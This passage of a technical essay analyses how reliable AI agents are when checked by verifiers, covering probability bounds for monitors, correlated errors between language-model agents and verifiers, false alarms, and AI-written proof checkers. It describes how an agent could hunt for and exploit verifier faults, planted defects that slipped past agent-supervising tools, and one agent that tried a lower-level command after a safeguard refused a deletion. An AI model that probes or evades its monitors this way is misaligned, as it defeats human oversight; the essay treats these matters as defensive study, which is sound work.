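The first term is what multiplying the failure rates would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 10% of the office's requests contain a forged approval. The agent and the verifier each mishandle a tenth of these, independently of each other, and neither mishandles any other request. Each then has an overall failure rate of 1%, and multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 requests. The actual rate is one in 1,000, because both fail on a hundredth of the forged approvals.

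In this example, the same requests are hard for both the agent and the verifier. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) allows the two programs to be developed by different methods, so each can have its own pattern of difficulty. The extra term is then the covariance of the two patterns, which can be negative. If the agent failed only on forged approvals and the verifier only on foreign currencies, and no request involved both, they would never fail together, which is better than independence. Two language models trained on similar text are less likely to have such complementary weaknesses.

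The covariance for a particular system is usually unknown. One could estimate it by counting joint failures, but in a good system these are too rare to give a reliable estimate.

### Sizewell B and the "possibly perfect" channel

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this for very simple verifiers. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor.

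The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the system was originally supposed to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs protecting), but the regulator accepted one in 1,000. The paper calculates that 99% confidence in one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 test demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 takes 46,000. Stricter targets soon become impossible to test. Aircraft regulators require critical functions to fail at most once in a billion hours, and Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, puts the testing time for that rate at 114,000 years.

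The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. An assessor might well believe, though not with certainty, that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby therefore describe it by the probability that it is imperfect, instead of by a failure rate. "Perfect" means it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. This is a stronger condition than having a valid proof, because the proof's specification could be wrong.

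They apply the same reasoning to monitors. For the office, let pA be the probability that the agent attempts a forbidden action at a random step, and pB the probability that the verifier has any fault that could make it approve one. The argument goes like this:

1. A forbidden action gets through only if the agent attempts it and the verifier approves it.
2. A faultless verifier never approves one. So whenever a forbidden action gets through, the agent has attempted it and the verifier is faulty.
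3. Assume the worst, that a faulty verifier approves every forbidden action. The probability that one gets through is then the probability that the agent attempts it and the verifier is faulty.
4. Whether the verifier has a fault was settled when someone built it. It tells us nothing about whether the agent will go wrong at this particular step. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability is at most pA × pB.

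Step 4 would not work if it used failure rates for both the agent and the verifier, because a request on which the verifier fails is probably a hard one, so the agent is more likely to fail on it too. Whether the verifier contains a fault at all, however, does not depend on the request.

One way to understand pB is as the share of verifiers with at least one fault, among all those that similar teams might have built for this job in the same way.

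The automaton for R2 has only two states per invoice, so a low pB is believable if proofs and tests of its code support it. A content filter such as Llama Guard 3, which missed 46% of the unsafe items in its test, is certainly imperfect. Its pB is therefore 1 and the bound is pA, which doesn't account for the harm the filter does stop.

### The same average, two different risks

With pA = 1% and pB = 5%, the bound is 0.05% per action. This is the figure that multiplying two failure rates gave at the start, but it means something quite different over a long run. Compare the possibly perfect verifier with one that misses a random 5% of forbidden actions:

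| Over 10,000 actions | 5% chance of having a fault | Misses a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that get through | At most 5 | 5 |
| Chance that any get through | At most 5% | About 99% |
| Typical outcome | None | 1 to 10 |
| Bad outcome | Up to 100 expected, if faulty | Slightly more than 10 |

The 0.05% chance applies once, to whether the verifier has a fault. Applying it separately to each of the 10,000 actions would wrongly make at least one failure almost certain. A verifier with no fault will never fail, whether it checks 10,000 actions or 10 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) states that a system's chance of surviving any period without failure is at least the probability that it has no faults.

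Which verifier is better depends on how much harm each unauthorised payment does. If a single one would ruin the company, the possibly perfect verifier is much better. If each costs a little and the bank refunds most of them, the steady trickle may be preferable to a small chance of 100 at once.

The risk of relying on one verifier also matters to anyone who oversees many companies. If 1,000 offices use the same verifier, a fault in it affects all of them at once. If they use 1,000 separately built verifiers, about 50 will be faulty, but it is very unlikely that all of them will be.

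### An agent that looks for the faults

An agent, unlike a reactor, might search for gaps in its protection system. Littlewood and Rushby do not analyse this case, but step 4 of their derivation would fail, because it assumes that a faulty verifier does not make forbidden actions more likely. If the agent can find and use the fault, the probability that it attempts a forbidden action, given a faulty verifier, could rise from 1% to nearly 100%, leaving only the bound pB.

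In the example, the limit for a single action rises from 0.05% to 5%. The chance that any forbidden action gets through over 10,000 actions is still at most 5%, because no agent can exploit a fault that doesn't exist. But if there is a fault, the number of forbidden actions that get through could approach 10,000 instead of 100.

Even an agent that isn't hostile can in effect search for a fault in the verifier, for example if it responds to a refused payment by trying another tool and then another wording. The company can limit the search by calling in a person after a few refusals. That helps less if the agent can read the verifier's source code and look for faults without making any requests.

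No limit of this kind applies to such an agent when the verifier has no chance of being perfect. If a filter misses 5% of harmful emails depending on their wording, that low miss rate gives little protection against an agent that can keep rewording. An estimate of pB must therefore count faults that ordinary requests would almost never trigger.

### Uncertainty about pA and pB

So far pA and pB have been known numbers, but in practice someone has to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If the agent does badly in tests, an assessor may wonder whether the company explained its approval procedure properly. The team that built the verifier worked from the same explanation, so the assessor's estimate for the verifier may change too.

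Suppose the explanation is equally likely to be clear or confused. If it is clear, pA is 0.1% and pB is 1%. If it is confused, pA is 1.9% and pB is 9%. The averages are still 1% and 5%, but the average of pA × pB is 0.086%, not the 0.05% given by multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all such shared problems into a third number, C, and assuming that the system always fails if one exists. The bound becomes

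C + (1 − C) × pA × pB,

where pA and pB are now estimates that leave the shared problems out. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. Improving pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each would make their product tiny but only halve the total, because C would remain. They chose this value for C with an eye to British nuclear practice, which recommends claiming no less than 1 in 100,000 for common causes.

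For the office, a 0.1% chance of a shared misunderstanding would raise the bound from 0.05% to about 0.15%. Shared misunderstandings would then account for two-thirds of the risk, and neither a better agent nor a better verifier could fix them.

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids C by using separate beliefs about pA and pB, without assuming that the beliefs are independent. The method multiplies the claimed limits and adds the doubts about them. If the company is 95% confident that pA is below 1% and 90% confident that pB is below 5%, it can be at least 85% confident that the bound is below 0.05%.

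The rule doesn't limit how high the failure rate could be in the other 15% of cases, which can matter enormously. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. The worst-case average failure rate is still about 5%, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and pB no worse than 1 in 10, the worst case drops to about 5 in a million. A firm upper limit on each number is therefore well worth establishing, even if it is loose.

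### Almost perfect verifiers

It is hard to become confident through testing that a verifier is perfect, because a long run without failures could also mean that it fails very rarely. Zhao and colleagues note that, under the weakest assumptions in their earlier work, even an infinite run of successes need not raise the probability of perfection.

They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a failure rate no higher than a tiny number ε. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. With ε at 1 in 10,000, it has about a 99% chance of handling all 100 without a failure, which is nearly as good as perfection.

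Let pB now be the probability that the verifier is not even quasi-perfect. If it is quasi-perfect, the whole system fails with probability at most ε, because the system can fail only when the verifier does. If not, the earlier argument applies. The new bound is

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

For 10,000 office actions, a similar 99% standard requires ε to be one in a million. With pA and pB unchanged, the bound rises only from 0.05% to 0.0501%.

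With quasi-perfection, tests can support a much lower pB. Zhao and colleagues give an illustration loosely based on the 27 missile programs. When the number of tests without a failure rises from 100,000 to 10 million, the upper limit on pB stays at 76% for perfection but falls from 74% to 0.014% for quasi-perfection with ε at one in a million.

Ten million tests would be infeasible for a reactor, but perhaps not for a small program. The rule checks in C-Trace, the data-protection monitor, took about two microseconds each, so ten million would take around 20 seconds. It is harder to generate test requests in the same proportions as real ones and to know the right answer to each.

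A nearly perfect verifier gives much less protection against an agent that looks for faults than against one that doesn't. Even if the verifier wrongly approves only one ordinary request in a million, an agent that finds such a request can send it every time.

### Most alarms may be false

A verifier that refuses every action has a pB of zero, since it never approves anything forbidden. It is also useless because it blocks every permitted action, so an evaluation has to count false alarms too.

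Suppose the agent attempts one forbidden action in 1,000. The verifier detects 95% of these, but also raises an alarm on 2% of permitted actions. For 100,000 actions, the numbers are:

| | Forbidden | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Approved | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real. The verifier wrongly flags only 2% of permitted actions, but there are 999 permitted actions for every forbidden one. Detecting every forbidden action would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

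Benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually contain far more attacks than ordinary work does. If half the actions in a test were forbidden, the same verifier's alarms would be right 98% of the time.

About 1 in 20,000 approved actions is forbidden, compared with 1 in 1,000 without the verifier. This figure depends as much on the agent as on the verifier. If an attack made the agent attempt a forbidden action one time in ten, about 1 in 180 approved actions would be forbidden, even if the verifier stayed the same.

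These figures also assume that somebody handles each alarm correctly. A manager who has seen 21 false alarms for every real one may stop reading them carefully. If the manager dismissed half of the real alarms, the combined detection rate would fall from 95% to less than 48%.

### What an unneeded intervention costs

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the overall risk of a monitored system by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the loss it causes and adding the results. A violation is missed only when both the agent and the verifier fail, but adding a verifier introduces a new risk of false alarms, which come from the verifier alone.

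If each alarm takes $20 of staff time, the 2,093 alarms cost about $42,000 and prevent 95 forbidden actions. The verifier is worth having if a forbidden action costs more than about $440 on average. It would easily be worth using for large payments, but probably not for every calendar change. The calculation leaves out the cost of delay, which could be much more than $20 if the verifier holds up the payroll.

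A false alarm can be dangerous in an emergency. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the main flight instruments. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it was free of faults would not have helped.

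Suppressing alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not register the faulty computer as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which could have given a warning much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

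## Do AI verifiers miss the same errors as the agents they check?

A language model that checks an agent's work certainly has some faults, so the argument about possibly perfect verifiers does not count in its favor. It can still be useful, but how useful depends on whether it approves the mistakes the agent makes, such as paying an invoice based on a forged approval.

### Models often make the same mistakes

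By 2025, researchers had good evidence that language models' errors overlap far more than chance would explain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors.

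Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. The researchers measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

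### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how this overlap affects oversight in a simple case where two models judge the same list of claims. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets, including simple facts, common misconceptions and film reviews. They call it a false agreement when both models accept the same false claim, which means nobody gets a warning.

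Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the ordinary correlation between their errors on those claims. Then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, then 0.5% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, five times as many.

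The models tended to answer "yes" too readily. At their usual setting, any two models both accepted 30.2% of false claims on average. A stricter threshold reduced this to 13.3%. If the models' errors were independent, the rate would be 9.3%, so correlation accounts for the other 4.0 percentage points.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answer. False agreement fell to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers (0.28 versus 0.25).

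Pairing models from different families helped surprisingly little. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

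Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. The company could ask both models whether the manager approved invoice 114 and, separately, whether the manager did not approve it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have both accepted a false statement. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be any lower. The floor doesn't count cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because these look the same as agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, for a typical pair of models, 8% to 37% of what they agreed on was false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%.

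### Models accept their own errors more readily

In those tests, neither model had written the claims. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that check their own work. Six small models that accept images and text answered medical questions from five datasets. Each model then judged all the wrong answers, including its own, without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

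The researchers found that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how readily each verifier accepted answers in general and how hard each model's errors were to spot. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

This could simply reflect the models' preference for their own style. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own right answers. Their bias towards their own wrong answers was 7 percentage points larger on average, though this gap varied widely among the six models. Shared blind spots could plausibly explain the gap, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

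These models were poor verifiers. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers, and nearly half of their verdicts were wrong. Larger models would probably do better, so the gap between how often a model accepts its own errors and how often it accepts other models' errors is more informative than the overall rates. When a model used its own verdicts as feedback for five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but approved at the end, and the model corrected at most 6%.

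### A better agent can be harder to check

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, examined a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers every question, a verifier reads the answers, and only the rejected questions go to an expensive model. They used mathematics problems and hid the answer key from the verifier, so they could count how many wrong answers it accepted.

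Rajput and colleagues first kept the verifier fixed (GPT-4o mini) and varied the model that answered. The verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The rate was about the same for the three largest models. They attribute the rise to subtler mistakes by stronger models, which can fool a verifier that has nothing in common with those models. A high rate of false acceptance therefore doesn't prove that the two models share blind spots.

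On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1, a stronger verifier, accepted about 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Sending nearly half of all questions to the expensive model defeats the purpose of a system meant to save money, but a company might accept that rejection rate for large payments.

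The researchers also retrained the cheap model on the expensive model's corrections, which made the cheap model worse. The true error rate of the answers users received ranged from 14% to 32%, but the verifier's estimate stayed near 3% throughout because it counted only errors the verifier could detect. The exact figures could easily change, since they come from a single training run, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A company that measures its agent's reliability by counting the verifier's rejections could be misled in the same way, so it also needs to check a sample of approved payments against the records of the bank and the manager.

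### Why asking again helps less each time

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why running an unreliable verifier several times, and accepting an answer only if it passes every time, helps less than expected.

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 answers, half of them wrong. It accepts every correct answer, and on the first check it also accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If repeated checks were independent, only about one wrong answer (500 × 0.3⁵) would pass all five of five checks, along with the 500 correct ones, so 99.8% of the accepted answers would be correct.

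But some wrong answers are more convincing than others. The first check removes mostly the obvious ones, so those that reach the second check are more convincing on average, and more than 30% of them pass. The wrong answers that remain become more convincing on average with each further check.

Han measures this effect by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. It is 0 if all wrong answers are equally convincing, and 1 if the verifier accepts each one either always or never. Han assumes that the probability of acceptance varies across wrong answers according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With an average of 30% and a correlation of 0.3, a wrong answer that has passed j checks passes the next with probability (0.7 + j)/(2.33 + j). This gives:

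| Check | Remaining wrong answers that pass | Wrong answers left | Accepted answers that are correct | The same, if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 150 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 77 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 48 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 33 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 25 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

After five checks, 25 wrong answers are left instead of one.

In this example, enough checks would eventually remove every wrong answer. That changes if the verifier has a blind spot, meaning a class of errors that it accepts however often it is asked. The limit then follows in three steps:

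1. Let p be the share of answers that are correct at the start, and s the share of wrong answers in the blind spot.
2. Every other wrong answer has some chance of rejection at each check, so with enough checks they all disappear.
3. What remains is p correct answers and (1 − p)s wrong ones, so the share of correct answers can never exceed p/(p + (1 − p)s).

If half the answers are wrong and a tenth of those are in the blind spot, the ceiling is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

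Extra checks can make accepted answers less reliable if the verifier also rejects correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a single check accepts an average of 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20, because the later checks discard correct answers faster than the most convincing wrong ones.

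All of these figures come from a mathematical model and simulations. Han had not yet applied the method to records from a real verifier. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) gives some evidence from real models. Its estimates of false acceptance, based on repeated verdicts, were 16 to 31 percentage points too low in all eight set-ups with Qwen models but about right for a Llama model. If a verifier always returns the same verdict on the same input, asking it again adds no information.

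### Voting among several models

The company could instead ask several different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

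9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

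That explanation is less likely to apply to exam-style questions, where the result was similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applies the same formula to a single verifier. The verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so its eight judgments were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

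### A test of independence

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a direct test for AI systems that write and check software. Testers measure how often the verifier misses flaws the agent introduced and how often it misses flaws planted independently of the agent. The first rate divided by the second is 1 if who made a flaw doesn't affect whether the verifier misses it, and more than 1 if the verifier is worse at catching the agent's flaws.

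Suppose the office's agent has produced 40 faulty payment orders in testing, and an auditor has written another 200. The verifier approves 12 of the agent's (30%) and 20 of the auditor's (10%), so the ratio is 3. If 2% of the agent's orders are faulty, then 0.6% of all its orders are faulty and get approved, whereas an estimate based only on the auditor's faulty orders would be 0.2%.

The 30% is based on only 40 faulty orders from the agent, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The planted flaws also have to be of the same kinds as the agent's and about as hard to spot. If the auditor writes only crude forgeries, the ratio will be high even for a verifier that shares nothing with the agent. Ghanem therefore recommends a separate ratio for each class of flaw. A verifier with a ratio of 1 can still be poor, since one that misses half of the agent's flaws and half of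 the planted ones also scores 1.

Ghanem had not run this test. The medical-image experiment is the closest thing to it, with other models' errors in place of planted flaws.

The various measures of shared error are easy to confuse:

| Work | What it measures | Value if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance | 0 |
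| Gorbett and colleagues | Correlation between two models' errors on the same false claims | 0 |
| Han | Correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Jin, Zhao and colleagues | Odds of accepting one's own errors, relative to other models' errors | 1 |
| Ghanem | Miss rate on the agent's own flaws, divided by the miss rate on planted flaws | 1 |

The symbol ρ means different things in different papers. For Gorbett and Han, a ρ of 0.3 is a moderate overlap, but for Ghanem it would mean a verifier that is unusually good at catching the agent's flaws. Rajput and colleagues use ρ for the size of the blind spot they gave a simulated verifier.

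### Which remedies work?

The remedy with the most evidence is to use a different model for the verifier than for the agent. The medical-image results support this, since every verifier was too lenient with its own errors. Gorbett's results suggest that also requiring a different model family adds little on average. Ghanem also cites two studies that repeated the missile-program experiment with AI coding agents. In one, a majority vote among three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent. Both studies tested programs that do the same job, so they are only indirect evidence about verifiers.

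Rajput and colleagues simulated four verifiers, any of which could reject an answer, and the remaining error rate fell from 25% to 14%. But they designed the verifiers to have independent blind spots, which real models don't seem to have.

Changing what the verifier sees can help even if the model stays the same, but not every change does. Jin, Zhao and colleagues first had the model solve the problem again without seeing its earlier answer. It made the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. They then developed MirageCheck, in which the model produces a rival answer and works out which detail in the image would distinguish it from the original. A fresh copy of the model looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and what it finds decides the verdict.

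The method's false acceptance rate averaged 40%, compared with 59% for the best competing method. The published averages imply that it also accepted fewer correct answers, about 62% compared with 84% for ordinary self-checking, so some of the gain comes from rejecting more answers overall, whether correct or not.

In the office example, the equivalent is replacing "Does this payment look right?" with "Is there a record that the manager clicked to approve invoice 114?" Ordinary code can answer a question that precise more reliably than a language model can.

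Ghanem argues that execution tests, code analysers and formal proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover. This is plausible, because a program that crashes on some input does so whether or not a model finds the code convincing. The matrix program that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* rejected is a good example. However, none of these studies measured Ghanem's ratio for such tools. The tools have limited coverage. Random testing, for example, finds inputs that crash a program but can easily miss a leak of salary data that causes no crash. Tests written by the agent's own model may also repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

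### Judgements that no rule expresses

None of these tools can detect whether an email misleads a supplier, or whether the agent's summary of an invoice leaves out something the manager would want to know. Nobody has a formal rule for such things, so the realistic alternatives to a language model are a person or no check at all. A person can't read every message a busy agent sends.

Model-based verifiers can catch many of an agent's errors even when their own errors are correlated with the agent's, which is the best argument for using them. In Gorbett's tests, the less accurate of two probes still disagreed with about 40% of the other's mistakes. The two strongest verifiers in Rajput's study caught over 90% of the wrong answers to hard problems.

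The company can limit the damage from shared errors by letting the model hold a payment or message but never approve one that R2 forbids. The automaton for R2 then still applies if the model misses something. An attestation based on the model should state only that a named model raised no objection, and should include that model's miss rate on the agent's own errors.

People can then review a sample of what the model approved. Choosing the cases where the models are least certain is better than choosing at random. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by certainty, 23% of the least certain tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. The reviewer should also write down a judgement before seeing the model's verdict. Ghanem predicts that people who see the verdict first will miss more of the same errors as the machine, and cites experiments in which people relied less on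 AI advice if they had to form their own view first.

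## Who checks the verifier?

If a second language model reviews the agent's work, someone may want to review the second model too, and then the reviewer of that model. Proofs have the same problem. If Dafny accepts a proof that the payment software obeys R2, the company is relying on Dafny, and a proof that Dafny is correct would need a checker of its own.

The usual way to end the regress is to make the last component small enough for people to examine directly. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short program can confirm each step, which is also the idea behind proof-carrying code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs an ideal use for language models because getting an invalid proof past the checker is "virtually impossible". That depends on the checker, however, and in tests in 2026, three existing proof checkers accepted invalid proofs.

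### A certificate, line by line

Those tests were part of a project that Philipp (2026) describes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. The project concerns solvers such as Z3. If a solver finds values that make a logical formula true, anyone can check them, but if it reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, there is nothing to check. Safety often depends on an "unsatisfiable" result, for example to show that no sequence of events leads to an unapproved payment.

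Philipp illustrates the remedy with four conditions, or clauses, about two statements x and y:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No choice of x and y satisfies all four. Here one can simply try the four combinations, but 300 statements would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver therefore supplies a certificate, which adds new clauses one at a time. Each comes with a hint that lists the earlier clauses to use, in order:

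| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x is true | 1, 2 | Supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 2. |
| 6 | The empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Takes x as true from clause 5. Clause 3 then makes y true, which contradicts clause 4. |

The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can make it true. Since each new clause follows from the earlier ones, the original four can't all be true together. The checker can be very simple because the hints list the clauses to use in order, so it never has to search.

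Even so, checkers can have bugs. lrat-check, which comes with the widely used tool drat-trim, accepts a certificate that consists only of the empty clause, with no hint. It should reject this certificate because it has nothing to derive a contradiction from. Philipp got lrat-check to "verify" that the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" contradict each other, although both hold whenever x₂ is true.

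### Checkers that AI agents wrote and proved

Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write new checkers and prove them correct. No human reviewed the code or the proofs. For each certificate format, the work went like this:

1. Agents wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every theorem. They proved that a checker that follows the specification accepts a certificate only if the claim is true.
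2. Isabelle generated a reference checker from these definitions.
3. Other agents wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust. They proved it correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. A human reviewed the specifications, and other agents searched them for counterexamples. The specifications were then off limits to the agents that had to meet them.

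Every format has two checkers except the one for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, which has only the Isabelle version. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their copies total about 5,100 lines.

This plan was circular. The fast checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust Z3, but they were verified with Verus, which turns a program into logical queries and accepts the program if Z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to each of them. Philipp's agents extended Z3 to issue a certificate with each answer, then checked the certificates for all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and the bit-vector checker accepted the other 16. The reference checkers don't depend on Verus or Z3, so this removes the circularity.

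The perfect score shows that the certificate format covers the code it was built for, but it is weaker evidence about other software. The 17 packages that weren't checkers were examples from an earlier tutorial and small tests of Verus's features.

The project also covered answer-set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of facts that fit a list of rules. The solver can report that no attack on a system exists, up to some limit, or that one set of countermeasures is the best. Both checkers accepted proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs of the solver clingo that used options the format supports. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

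Certification was fairly quick. Checking all 3,726 answers and the translations behind them took 22 minutes on a laptop, about as long as Verus took to verify the packages.

### Faults in the tools people already use

Philipp found faults in three proof checkers and five solvers by comparing existing tools with the new checkers and with other independent tests. Someone had already reported the fault in lrat-check, one of the three checkers. Another, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes −010 to mean −8 and then finds a contradiction between two unrelated clauses.

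The solver clasp, clingo's search component, reported that a program had no solution when it had two. In a security analysis, this error could hide two attacks. clasp also reported wrong optima, and Z3 gave wrong answers to some questions about finite sets. The project's queries didn't use the affected features, and the new checkers reject the bad certificates. The maintainers of clasp fixed both of its faults within three days of the bug report.

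The solver Sundance failed in a way that even a perfect proof checker can't detect. In one test, a script assumes that x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes that x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and returned a proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. The new checker for such proofs correctly accepted it as valid, but the proof doesn't answer the question in the script. A checker must therefore also read the original question and confirm that the proof is about that question, just as the bank has to confirm that a hardware signature covers the payment order it received.

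### What the agents' own tests missed

To check that Verus sends Z3 the right queries, the agents wrote a formal semantics, or definition of meaning, for the language Verus uses just before the final translation. The semantics failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own tool had reported complete success every time.

In the fourth review, the reviewer built a file containing a specially chosen name, which the translation validator and the certificate checker split into parts differently. Each program approved its own reading, so a false claim was both validated and certified. After they were repaired, the programs agreed on two million altered or random inputs.

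A checker can also reach the right verdict and then print the wrong one. When someone swapped the "accept" and "reject" exits in one of the fast checkers, Verus still verified the program, even though it now printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit.

Philipp also had defects planted on purpose, to find out which safeguard would stop them:

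| Type of defect | Planted | Got through at first |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a false claim | 5 | 0 |
| Error in the translation to solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

None of the 44 attacks on the checkers and the translation succeeded, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the tools that supervise the agents did. For example, one tool stopped agents from changing a specification in a file editor but not from a command line. Another searched the code one line at a time, so it missed a forbidden instruction split across two lines. After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect. This is only weak evidence that they would stop new attacks, since the repairs were designed for these ones.

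The supervising tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could in principle rewrite them. They therefore don't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. This is a practical concern even with cooperative agents. When a safeguard refused to delete a leftover code branch, the coordinating agent tried a lower-level command that the safeguard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

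### What remains trusted

Philipp publishes a "trust manifest" with each result, which lists whatever the result still depends on. The main items are:

- the Isabelle kernel and code generator, and the compilers for both kinds of checker;
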